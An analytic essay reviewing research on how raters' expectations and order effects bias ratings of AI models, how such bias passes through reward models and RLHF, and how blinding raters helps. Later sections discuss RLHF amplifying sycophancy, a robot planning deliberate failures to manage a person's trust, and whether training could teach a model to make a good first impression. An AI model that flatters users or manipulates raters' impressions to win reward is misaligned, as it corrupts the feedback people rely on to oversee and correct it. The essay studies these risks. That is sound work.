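The ratings of the separate videos are more relevant to raters of AI models, and their average was about the same whatever the order. If people had let their opinion of earlier videos influence each rating, the average should have changed with the order. Suppose a failure deserves a 1, a partial success a 4 and a success a 7. A rater who gives a weight of 0.8 to the current video and 0.2 to the average of the earlier ones would average 3.6 over the six videos if the failures came first, and 4.4 if they came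 last. Luebbers and colleagues had only about 18 people in each group, but they might well have detected a gap of almost a full point.

This is some of the best evidence that people can score individual pieces of work fairly and still give a biased overall verdict. However, there was little room for bias in the individual scores, because whether a robot has delivered a part is hardly open to interpretation.

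Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, used a gentler test, in which the AI system made at most one error. Their 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw 14 images with the system's verdict on each one. When the system erred, it flagged something harmless as dangerous. The error was mild or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

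Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, but among late errors, severity made a larger difference. Average trust was 2.72 after a severe error on the last image, the lowest figure in the experiment, and 3.35 after a mild one. The latter is higher than the average for early errors, so lateness alone did no obvious harm to trust.

Freel and colleagues describe this as recency, but their evidence for it is weak. Every significant difference between individual groups involved the people who saw a severe error last in the military setting. They reported less trust than people who saw a mild error or none, but none of the significant differences was with people who saw a severe error on the first image, the comparison that would isolate timing. Each of the 16 groups had about 23 people, so only large differences could reach significance.

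The participants' comments suggest that they often forgave early errors when good work followed. One moderator said the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool" after getting only the first image wrong. Others remained unconvinced, including one who wrote that the 13 correct answers after the first mistake didn't mean anything, because the system had proved that it could make substantial errors.

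### Why both early and late failures can seem worse

Part of the conflict comes from when researchers measure trust. Luebbers and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Desai's group asked people at regular intervals whether they trusted a robot. Trust fell steeply when the robot became unreliable and rose slowly when it performed well again. If this is typical, people trust a system least just after it fails. A researcher who measures trust at the end will then find a recency effect, because people who saw the failure early have had time to recover. One who averages trust over the whole session will find what looks like a primacy effect, because an early failure lowers more of the ratings.

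The timing of an error matters more when the error is severe. Suppose a person's trust starts at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each good output moves it a tenth of the way to 1, a mild error moves it a tenth of the way to 0, and a severe error moves it 30% of the way to 0. After 14 outputs with one mild error, trust will be 0.91 if the error came first and 0.83 if it came last. If the error was severe, trust will be 0.87 if it came first and 0.65 if it came last. The 13 good outputs almost erase the effect of an early error, even a severe one, while a late error still has its full effect. This resembles what Freel and colleagues found, although they also cite an experiment by Rossi's group in which severe errors did more harm at the beginning.

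The same rule predicts the wrong direction for the insect experts. It predicts that people who saw 21 errors followed by 19 correct labels would end with trust of about 0.9, and that people who saw the reverse would end at about 0.1. But the experts who saw the errors first gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy. Forgetting can't explain this, so something must have stopped the later successes from counting. The experts may have misread correct labels as doubtful ones, as in Rabin and Schrag's model, or lost interest in a system that had failed so often in their own field. Twenty-one errors in a row are also much harder to excuse as a slip than one error in 14.

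How often people give a judgment may matter too. In a study that Luebbers and colleagues describe, people watched a film of a frisbee player whose skills appeared in rising or falling order. Viewers showed primacy if they judged the player only at the end, but not if they judged each skill. This is roughly what Hogarth and Einhorn would expect for a short, simple task. But the people who looked at 14 images also gave a single judgment at the end, and any order effect they showed was recency.

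A rater who sees one early mistake followed by good work will therefore probably stop holding it against the model. A long run of early failures is more likely to do lasting damage to later ratings, particularly if the rater knows the subject well enough to see how bad the failures are. If developers ask for an overall rating at the end of a session, a serious failure in the last few minutes could outweigh a lot of earlier success.

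### From one kind of task to another

People also use one AI model for many jobs, so a bad start at one could affect what they expect at another. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people three tasks in random order, all with the same simulated assistant. It answered 30% of the questions correctly when checking grammar, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when identifying things in pictures. Each task had ten trials. Before each task and after each trial, people estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be correct.

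After allowing for differences in people's usual level of optimism about AI, a person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis without this adjustment gave a figure of just over 4 points, which is probably too high because someone who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates for every task, whether or not anything carries over.

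The assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting estimate for the next. This is better evidence because the assistant's accuracy didn't depend on anyone's temperament. Once the researchers controlled for people's final estimates, actual accuracy no longer helped predict the next starting estimate, so it seems to have affected that estimate through the impression people had formed. Since the order of the tasks was random, this is good evidence that a model's early performance creates an expectation about later work, even work of a different kind.

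It is less clear that this was a mistake. A system that fails at grammar may well be worse than average at planning trips, so a user who has seen it fail has some reason to be careful. Biswas and colleagues assume instead that a rational person would start afresh with each task. To say whether 3 points in 10 is too much, we would need to know how closely a model's abilities at different tasks are correlated. Edward Thorndike had the same difficulty with ratings of army officers.

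The effect could be large for someone who moved from the worst task to the best, or the reverse. If one person finished a task with an estimate of 90% and another with 40%, they would start the next task about 15 points apart. If their starting estimates carried as much weight as five outputs and they followed Bayes' rule, the gap would shrink to 5 points after ten trials. But the participants' estimates moved only about half as far as the rule requires, so the gap would still be about 10 points when the task ended.

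In this experiment, people saw the assistant's answer and the correct answer after every trial, even when they had chosen to do the work themselves. Ordinary users who do a task themselves never find out whether the assistant would have succeeded. The participants were more likely to hand a question to the assistant if they thought it was accurate, so outside the experiment a low expectation can last because people who hold it see less evidence that could correct it. Paid raters are better protected because they have to keep judging the model whatever they think of it.

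Some differences between raters come from their general trust in automation rather than from the model's behavior. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of that trust began with estimates about 8 points higher. So when two raters disagree about a model, a developer can't assume that one of them had a bad early experience with it.

### A good model with a bad description

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used real language models and open-ended tasks, which is closer to how people use AI now. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page introduced the model by name and showed scores for its abilities. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a stronger model than the one they got for another third, and described a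 weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write a job application message, and invent funny acronyms.

Before they used the model, people who had been promised too much rated its expected usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, while people who had been promised too little rated them at 3.96 (*d* = 0.43). The two groups rated its intelligence at 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7, respectively (*d* = 0.66).

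According to one sentence in the paper, participants answered this first questionnaire before seeing the web page. If so, the page couldn't have caused the difference. But chance would rarely produce such a large gap in the intelligence ratings (p = 0.0009), so the sentence is probably a mistake.

After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed. People given an inflated description lowered their opinion, people given a modest one raised theirs, and opinions changed more when the description was further from the truth. Morabito and colleagues state that the gap didn't close completely, but they report neither the groups' average ratings after use nor a test of the difference between them, so the remaining gap could have been large or trivial.

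The groups also had different models. The descriptions gave a model the name of another from the same family, so nobody could oversell the best model or undersell the worst. As a result, two thirds of the people with an inflated description had one of the two weakest models, and two thirds of those with a modest description had one of the two strongest. Some of the narrowing may therefore be an accurate response to what the models did, although the relationship between the description and the size of the correction held after the researchers allowed for this. If people still preferred the oversold models at the end, they did so despite having worse ones, so the description influenced them more than the remaining gap suggests.

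The researchers conclude that users are "still rating the pitch, not the product", mainly because changes in people's opinions had almost no connection with the quality of the work they produced but a strong one with whether the model had met their expectations. This doesn't establish bias, because someone who expects GPT-5, gets GPT-3.5 and notices the difference would be right to say that the model fell short and to lower her rating. The measure of quality was also rough. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with the average of three human raters, who agreed with one another about as little. With so much noise, the study could easily have missed a modest link between quality and opinion.

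The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, while the model's real ability did, so there is no sign here of an expectancy effect on the result. The description did change how people worked. On the acronym task, those who thought they had a weak model sent fewer and longer messages and treated it more like a partner, while those who thought they had a strong one sent short commands. Low expectations can evidently make people try harder, as well as give up like the user who expects little of her coding assistant and doesn't bother to attach the error message.

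A modest description of a model may also make the same work look better. After each task, participants rated whether the model had fallen short of their expectations (1), met them (2) or exceeded them (3). On the acronym task, the average was 2.37 among people given a modest description and 2.06 among those given an inflated one. This looks like a contrast effect, but participants were explicitly comparing the model with their expectations, which makes such a result more likely, and those given the modest description also had better models. The other two tasks showed no significant difference.

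None of these answers is a rating of a fixed output, so we can only guess how the descriptions would have affected such a rating. If a rater gave her expectation a weight of 0.2, the initial gap of 0.67 points in perceived intelligence would shift her rating on a similar scale by about 0.13 points, and by less once she had used the model for a while. A description also conveys only a reputation, as Rosenthal and Jacobson's "bloomer" label did, and Sarnoff's results suggest that an impression from direct experience would be harder to change.

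## What a biased rating does to scores and to training

A shift of a tenth of a point in a rating may change nothing or may decide which of two models a developer releases, depending on how the developer uses the ratings. Raters very often compare two answers from the same model, and in that case a rater's general opinion of the model usually makes no difference.

### When a bias cancels

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to another:

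chance of preferring A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Suppose a model's good start makes a rater like it more, and this adds an amount b to the score of everything it writes. When she compares two of its answers, the gap is (r_A + b) − (r_B + b) = r_A − r_B, so she picks the same answer as she would have without the bias.

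*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training directly from comparisons, gives a more general version. Changing the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the model that training would ideally produce. Training makes some answers to a prompt more likely relative to others, so a bonus that all of them share has no effect.

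A bias that affects a rater's opinion of both answers equally doesn't change which one she prefers. Much ordinary training data avoids the effects of a bias about a particular model this way, because in the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the same model writes both answers in each pair. The same applies to a rater's mood within a conversation. A reward model treats the earlier turns as part of the prompt, so if the third turn annoyed a rater and she now thinks equally less of both candidates for the fourth, her annoyance doesn't affect the comparison.

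### When it does not cancel

When a rater scores one answer on its own, there is no second answer to cancel the bias. If goodwill adds 0.4 points to each score, it adds 0.4 points to the model's average, and a developer who compares that average with last year's will mistake the goodwill for progress. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI models that grade essays, found much the same for severity, a rater's stable tendency to score harshly or leniently. Severity clearly mattered when the scores were used as absolute measures. Correcting for it reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges in a ranking of the judges, but chance could explain every reversal.

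Comparisons have other advantages. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators judged outputs whose quality ranking the researchers had set in advance. The ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended one, against 0.15 for scores on a detailed rubric, although the difference was much smaller on a second measure. A comparison also took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. *JudgmentBench* did not test whether comparisons protect against bias from raters' expectations, and they do so only if the expectation applies equally to both answers.

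A rater's bias toward one model affects the result when she compares its answers with another model's. If two models are equally good, but a good start with the first leads her to add 0.4 to its scores, she will prefer it about 60% of the time, because σ(0.4) is about 0.60, where σ is the logistic function. Public leaderboards often report preferences in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 60% preference is a lead of about 70 points, here due entirely to her expectation.

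Nobody has measured this figure for people who compare AI models. It is plausible, because the average bias Malouff and Thorsteinsson found among graders also works out to about 60%. But those graders marked one piece of work at a time, and seeing a competing answer might make a rater fairer.

A bias of 0.4 can reverse a result only when the two models are close. If the other model is better by 1, it will still win 65% of the comparisons instead of 73%. But if it is better by only 0.2, it will win 45% instead of 55%, and the developer will choose the wrong model. Successive checkpoints of one model can easily be this close, so if a rater knows which checkpoint is new and expects it to be better, that expectation could decide the outcome.

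Good will might also help only ambiguous answers. Suppose a model writes a clear answer and a vague one of equal quality. A well-disposed rater reads the vague answer in the best light, which adds 0.4 to its score, and prefers it 60% of the time, while a rater with a grudge reads it in the worst light and prefers it 40% of the time. The bias no longer cancels, even though both answers come from the same model. If most raters were well disposed, the reward model would learn to favor vagueness. This follows from the formula and the idea that bias affects only ambiguous answers, but it is untested.

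### How a reward model could learn a grudge

A reward model isn't given the name of the model that wrote an answer, but it can still learn a bias for or against a particular model if that model's writing is recognizable, which it usually is. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test on four other models, accuracy was still over 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts.

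If raters disliked one of the five chatbots, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize phrases that chatbot often uses. It would then give lower scores to answers containing those phrases from any model, including the one being trained.

Versions of a single model are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the program was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When the texts came from one model and differed only in the method of choosing each word, it did little better than chance. Sun and colleagues did not test successive checkpoints. The more alike two checkpoints' texts are, the less a reward model can learn from them about a bias between the two, even if the raters knew which checkpoint wrote which text.

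### Why more raters do not help

Because averaging can't remove an error that raters share, that error limits how accurate an average can be. If m raters score the same output, the variance of the error in their average (the square of its typical size) is

τ² + σ²/m

where τ is the typical size of the shared error and σ is the typical size of each rater's own. (This σ is a standard deviation and has nothing to do with the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.) Only the second term shrinks as m grows. The table gives the typical error of the average when σ is 1 point.

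| Raters | No shared error | Shared error of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A developer who calculates the margin of error from the spread of the ratings will get the figures in the middle column whether or not the raters share an error, because a shared error doesn't make them disagree. With 1,000 raters who share an error, she would think her average is ten times more precise than it is.

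Raters in one group, such as people who work for the same vendor, sometimes share errors that other groups don't make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the effect with a standard formula from survey research. If raters work in groups of 200 and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. Adding more groups would reduce the effect of these errors, but not the effect of an expectation that every group shares.

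The usual quality checks are also poor at finding a shared bias. Raters with the same bias tend to agree with one another, which looks like reliability. Developers test a reward model by checking whether it predicts human choices left out of its training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same raters made both those choices and the ones used in training, a reward model that has learned their bias will pass.

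### From a few points of preference to a change in behavior

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, a possible source of shared error that they call *rater state bias*. This is still a hypothesis, but their arithmetic applies equally to shared error caused by raters' expectations.

Suppose a fifth of the comparisons between two equally good styles of answer come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to choose the first style. The first style's share of wins then rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, from 50% to 53%. To fit this, the reward model must score the first style about 0.12 higher.

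Training can enlarge that lead. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, and the weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in reward matters. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of an answer in the favored style by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the odds rise by 13%. With λ at 0.1, they more than triple, and a style would go from 10% of the answers to 27%. These values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the size of the effect in real systems is unknown, and that later stages of training may dilute or override it.

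A related question is whether the inconsistency in human ratings leans in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets in which people had rated the same or very similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In one, a person rated an exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, where people judged how harmful a request was, the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

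Random noise shouldn't produce a skew like this, so adding more ratings wouldn't remove it. But the link may be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The data also don't include what the raters expected. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how faulty judgments affect reward models by reversing some of the human choices in a public dataset. To halve the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers, Wu had to reverse 16% of the choices for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. This result seems reassuring because a bias of 0.4 changes at most about 10 choices in 100, fewer than in either case.

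However, Wu reversed those choices at random, so they favored no particular kind of answer. A bias pushes in one direction, and a reward model can learn that direction long before the overall gap has halved. A bias also changes the most choices where two answers are nearly equal, and errors there did by far the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices with the smallest gaps, almost nothing was left of the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. (A real bias would reverse only some of the close choices.)

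The damage was also hard to detect. With 10% of the choices reversed at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With half of them reversed, picking the answer with the highest reward was no better than picking one at random, but the rewards still rose as the number of candidate answers grew.

Asking raters for their reasons may not expose a bias either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two answers and then explained their choice on a page that sometimes presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. The short justifications NVIDIA collected could also be sincere and still leave out what swayed the rater.

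### Where the loop would stop

These steps could in principle form a loop in which an expectation changes the ratings, the ratings change the reward model, the reward model changes the AI model's behavior, and the new behavior shapes what raters expect next. No study has traced an expectation through the whole loop.

The best evidence on the later steps concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that when training pressure is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Raters can create that difference only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If both answers agree with the user, a preference for agreement applies equally to both and cancels, as good will towards a single model does.

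They then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the average reward was higher for agreeing with the mistake. Generating more candidate answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The experiment therefore seems to be solid evidence that rewards affect behavior, but it is weaker evidence that human bias created those rewards, because it didn't trace them back to particular raters.

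If the bias comes from a rater's expectation, the loop would most often stop between the rating and the reward model. When both answers come from the same checkpoint and the rater's good will helps them equally, the comparison contains no bias for the reward model to learn. When they come from different models, the reward model can learn the bias only by linking it to some feature of the text. The next step, training the model on that reward, can fail too, because training can't make a style more common if the model never writes in it.

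Even a bias that gets through all these steps might not keep growing. If raters hold a grudge against a model, training on their choices would push it away from the habits by which they recognize it. They might then stop recognizing it, and the grudge would no longer affect their ratings. If they favor a model, training would strengthen its habits, which could sustain their good will. But once nearly every candidate answer has the favored style, comparisons between them cancel the bonus again. The model would probably end up with a lasting tilt towards one style, rather than getting steadily better or worse because of its reputation. This argument is based on the formula, so it doesn't cover decisions that people make directly, without a reward model, such as rejecting a good checkpoint because of an old grudge.

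### Would training teach a model to make a good first impression?

If early behavior affects later ratings, a model could gain from impressing its raters at the start. Whether training would teach it to do so depends on *credit assignment*, meaning which of the model's actions the training method rewards for a given result.

If a model writes every turn of a conversation and a rater scores the whole conversation at the end, training will reinforce an opening that made the rater more generous later. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how early actions can build trust for later ones. In its experiment, a robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person could step in whenever it reached for something. The glass was worth the most points. A robot that ignored people's trust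 reached for the glass first, and people often stopped it. A robot that planned ahead using a model of how trust grows moved the bottles first and the glass last. People stopped it from taking the glass 31% less often in an online experiment with 201 participants, and 71% less often in a small test with a real robot.

In simulations where the robot would probably drop the glass, its best plan sometimes included deliberately failing with the bottles so that an overly trusting person would take the glass away from it. Chen and colleagues had given the robot its model of trust, so it didn't learn this strategy from ratings. But the example shows that when a reward covers a whole interaction, managing the other person's expectations can increase it.

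In much of today's preference data, raters judge only the answer to the final prompt, so the reward applies to that answer and not to the earlier turns. Those turns are fixed text, often written by another model.

Across separate conversations, ordinary training gives a model no incentive to build up a rater's goodwill. Suppose a model's excellent work on Monday makes a rater more generous on Tuesday. Training uses each day's rating to adjust only that day's behavior, so Tuesday's extra generosity never rewards what the model did on Monday.

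This is an argument about how training works, and nobody seems to have tested it with human raters. The closest evidence comes from a simple game with the same structure in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). In each round, a program could give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it to maximize only its score in the current round. Programs trained with ordinary learning methods almost never made the trade, as intended.

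Two changes could break this. The first was to train many copies of the program at once and repeatedly replace the worst 20% with copies of the best. Programs that invested were receiving returns on their earlier investments, so they scored well and survived, and investing often spread. AI developers do something similar when they compare several training runs and continue with the one that raters like best. If the same raters follow a run from the start, a good early checkpoint could raise the scores of later ones and make developers more likely to choose that run. Developers choose among far fewer candidates than there were in these experiments, so the selection pressure would probably be weak.

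The second was Q-learning, a learning method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. In three of five runs, the program went on investing 80% to 90% of the time. It had usually invested in the previous round too, so investing tended to coincide with a good reward, and the method assigned investing a high value for rewards it hadn't caused. Absolute ratings of AI models could mislead in the same way. If a model has had an impressive style for weeks, its raters may be in a generous mood whenever they see that style, and training will credit the style with the higher ratings that the mood caused. Comparing two answers in the same style avoids this problem because the mood affects both equally.

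Moving the programs between copies of the game, so that one program's investment benefited another, nearly always removed the problem. The same method did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender.

A model may learn to make a good first impression even if it isn't rewarded for later good will, because every rated answer is a chance to please someone immediately. For example, users' thumbs-up clicks probably helped make GPT-4o flattering, though no one rewarded it for what those users would think a week later.

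## Hiding the model's identity and history from raters

*Blinding* means hiding from raters which model wrote an answer or how that model behaved earlier. A rater who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't mark it down for the model's earlier behavior. Morabito and colleagues, among others, recommended blinding after their experiment with misleading descriptions of models. How well it works depends on what the developer hides and how much raters can work out for themselves.

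### What a developer can hide

A developer can hide a model's name, its version, its earlier outputs, and the scores other people gave it. The table shows how far each measure blocks the three ways early behavior can affect a later rating.

| What the developer hides | Rater has met the model before | Rater sees the model's earlier turns | Rater has heard about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Closed, unless she recognizes the style | Open | Closed, unless she recognizes the style |
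| Version | Mostly open | Open | Partly closed: she can't expect an improvement from the newest version |
| Earlier outputs | Closed only if she never saw them | Closed | Open |
| Other people's scores | Open | Open | Partly closed |

Hiding the version is useful when raters already know the model's name. A company's own testers know whose model they are testing, but they don't need to know which checkpoint is newer.

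A rater can't forget outputs she has already seen, but a developer can keep her from connecting them with the answer she is rating, as Surge AI did by swapping its labels. Within a single conversation, the developer has to remove or replace the earlier turns, because hiding the model's name or label makes no difference. Other people's scores are the easiest to hide, and doing so is probably worthwhile, given how much one word about a trainee changed medical teachers' scores.

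### Grading pupils without their names

Malouff's graders who saw no presentation were in effect blinded, but none of them knew the student anyway. In *Considerate, Unfair, or Just Fatigued?*, Gurung, Botelho and colleagues (2022) tested how nine teachers graded their own pupils. The teachers had already graded written answers in middle-school mathematics from 0 to 4, with names visible. Some weeks later they graded 98 of these answers again without names, mixed with answers from other teachers' pupils.

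On average, the teachers gave 0.163 points more when they knew who the pupil was. The 95% interval runs from −0.137 to 0.463, so the true difference could be a moderate bonus for known pupils, a small penalty, or nothing. Without one teacher, who regraded 19 answers, the average difference falls to about 0.06. The named grading always came first, so the difference could also have come from teachers becoming stricter between the two gradings.

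In interviews, all the teachers said they considered what they knew about a pupil, and several said they used grades to encourage effort. Gurung and colleagues suspect that this raised the grades of pupils whom teachers saw as weak. If so, hiding the names removed a leniency that raters have little reason to show an AI model.

Chan (2025), in *Exploring Anonymous Marking to Mitigate Marking Bias*, describes a Greek study that better separates the effect of names from changes in the examiners over time. Examiners marked 400 nursing exam scripts with names, then marked them again without names two months later. Only the women's grades fell. If the examiners had simply become stricter, the men's grades would have fallen too, so the names probably affected the first marks, though by revealing the students' sex and not their earlier work. Chan also cites a review of 33 works on anonymous marking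 that found no consistent effect.

Chan describes a literature teacher who began marking anonymously and was astonished to find she had given the same student an A on one paper and a C on the next, which had rarely happened before. The formula for blended ratings predicts something like this, but this is one teacher's recollection, and the second paper may simply have been worse.

### The same text with a different label

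Experiments on "human" and "AI" labels are much larger. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from online workers who compared a text by a person with one by an AI model. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Without labels, workers could barely tell which text was which, guessing wrong about half the time on two tasks and 43% of the time on the third. The table shows how often workers preferred the text a person had actually written.

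| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an encyclopedia entry | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarizing a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Correct labels raised the human text's share by 15 to 16 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22, but blinding removed both effects. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the labels had an effect of about 0.7 points for the rephrased texts, well above the 0.4 in the earlier example of a rater's good will.

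Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary passages for style and chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 61.5% when it was labeled as human-written. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people rated how far they trusted answers to health questions. Average trust was 3.80 out of 5 for answers labeled "human" and 3.67 for those labeled "AI". Eye-tracking showed that people looked at an answer's text more often when it was labeled "AI", so a label may change how carefully people read as well as the score they give.

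None of these experiments compared one AI model with another, where a general dislike of AI would apply to both answers and cancel out. The results do show that people who can't find a difference between the texts will still judge by the label. A model's name could have the same effect on a rater who has past experience with that model, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Blinded assessors in clinical trials

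Medical researchers have studied blinding for much longer. In many trials, an assessor must judge something like the depth of a wrinkle or the movements of a patient with Parkinson's disease. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may see more improvement in them.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) combined 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same outcome (*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*). The unblinded assessors rated the treatment's benefit 0.23 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). This exaggerated the effect by 68%, from about 0.34 standard deviations to about 0.57.

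The blinded and unblinded assessors differed in more than whether they knew the treatment. In at least five of the trials, the unblinded assessor was the doctor who had treated the patient, and several of the blinded assessors worked from photographs or video. The figure is therefore most relevant to developers who rate a checkpoint they built themselves.

For outcomes that either happen or don't, researchers compare odds ratios. Suppose blinded assessors find that a treatment multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, and unblinded assessors find 0.57. The ratio is 0.57/0.80, or 0.71. A ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, found an average ratio of 0.71 across 66 trials that used both kinds of assessor.

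The main contrary evidence comes from *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which compared trials that blinded their assessors with similar trials that did not. It found no average difference, even for subjective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) later reviewed 47 studies of both types.

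| Source | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Salazar and colleagues | Both kinds of assessor in the same trial | 0.71 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Both kinds of assessor in the same trial | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, adjusted for other flaws | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

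The last two rows are probably not independent. The adjusted figure comes from a single study of 46 meta-analyses, and the result from Moustgaard and colleagues is also based on 46 meta-analyses. Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty of the adjusted figure as very low.

Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial gives better evidence about bias than comparing separate trials, just as it is better to give graders the same essay. Trials without blinding can differ from blinded ones in size, patients and general quality, and any of these differences could hide a bias or be mistaken for one. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may explain their result, and they advise researchers to continue blinding. However, trials that use both kinds of assessor may be the ones where somebody already suspected a bias, so the 0.71 figure could overstate the bias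 in an ordinary trial.

### When raters recognize the model anyway

Blinding fails if the rater can tell which model wrote the answer. Programs can recognize a chatbot's writing, but direct tests of how well people do this are hard to find. The workers who couldn't tell a person's text from a model's were doing a different task, and most of them rated only a few texts.

The nearest comparison is an experiment on scientific papers. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave 20 researchers the titles and abstracts of five papers each and asked which of five candidates had written each one. The researchers ranked the true author first only 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from random guessing. An AI model did so 42% of the time. People may therefore be poor at identifying a writer from an abstract alone, but a rater who has read hundreds of complete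 answers from one model has far more to go on, including its recurring phrases and formatting habits.

Raters may also try to identify the model they are rating. Chan quotes a philosophy teacher who noticed that, when she marked anonymously, she kept trying to work out who had written each paper. Raters can sometimes identify an AI model just by asking its name, unless the developer rules out such prompts, as NVIDIA did.

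Public leaderboards that collect votes on pairs of unnamed answers depend on voters mostly not recognizing the models. Occasional recognition biases the results only slightly. Suppose two models are equally good, voters recognize them in 30% of comparisons, and in those they choose the more popular model 60% of the time. The popular model would then get 53% of all votes, a lead of about 21 Elo points. If voters recognized the models in every comparison, the lead would be about 70 points. The bias would be greater if enthusiasts for one model both recognized it more often and voted more often.

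Developers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters, after they have scored an answer, to guess which model wrote it. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* describes a trial in which assessors guessed whether each patient had received the real treatment. The trial used the Bang index, which for two treatments is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, so 0 is no better than chance. The index was 0.09 for patients who had the real treatment and −0.10 for the rest. If 100 raters saw answers from a new checkpoint and 60 guessed "new", 30 guessed "old" and 10 said they didn't know, the index would be 0.30.

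Raters may have guessed "new" because they thought the answer was good and assumed that newer models are better. In that case, the blinding may have worked.

Reporting that raters were "blind" doesn't explain how they were kept blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reports state that the assessors were blinded, but five don't explain how this was maintained.

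### What automated judges add

Developers often use AI models as judges, and an experimenter can repeatedly show a judge the same answers with and without the models' names. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer doctors' clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question. When names were hidden, each judge ranked its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

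For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking but named the model that wrote each answer. The preference on these questions was 1.24 positions without names and 1.15 with them, so hiding the names did not reduce it. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to familiar features of the answers, such as style and formatting.

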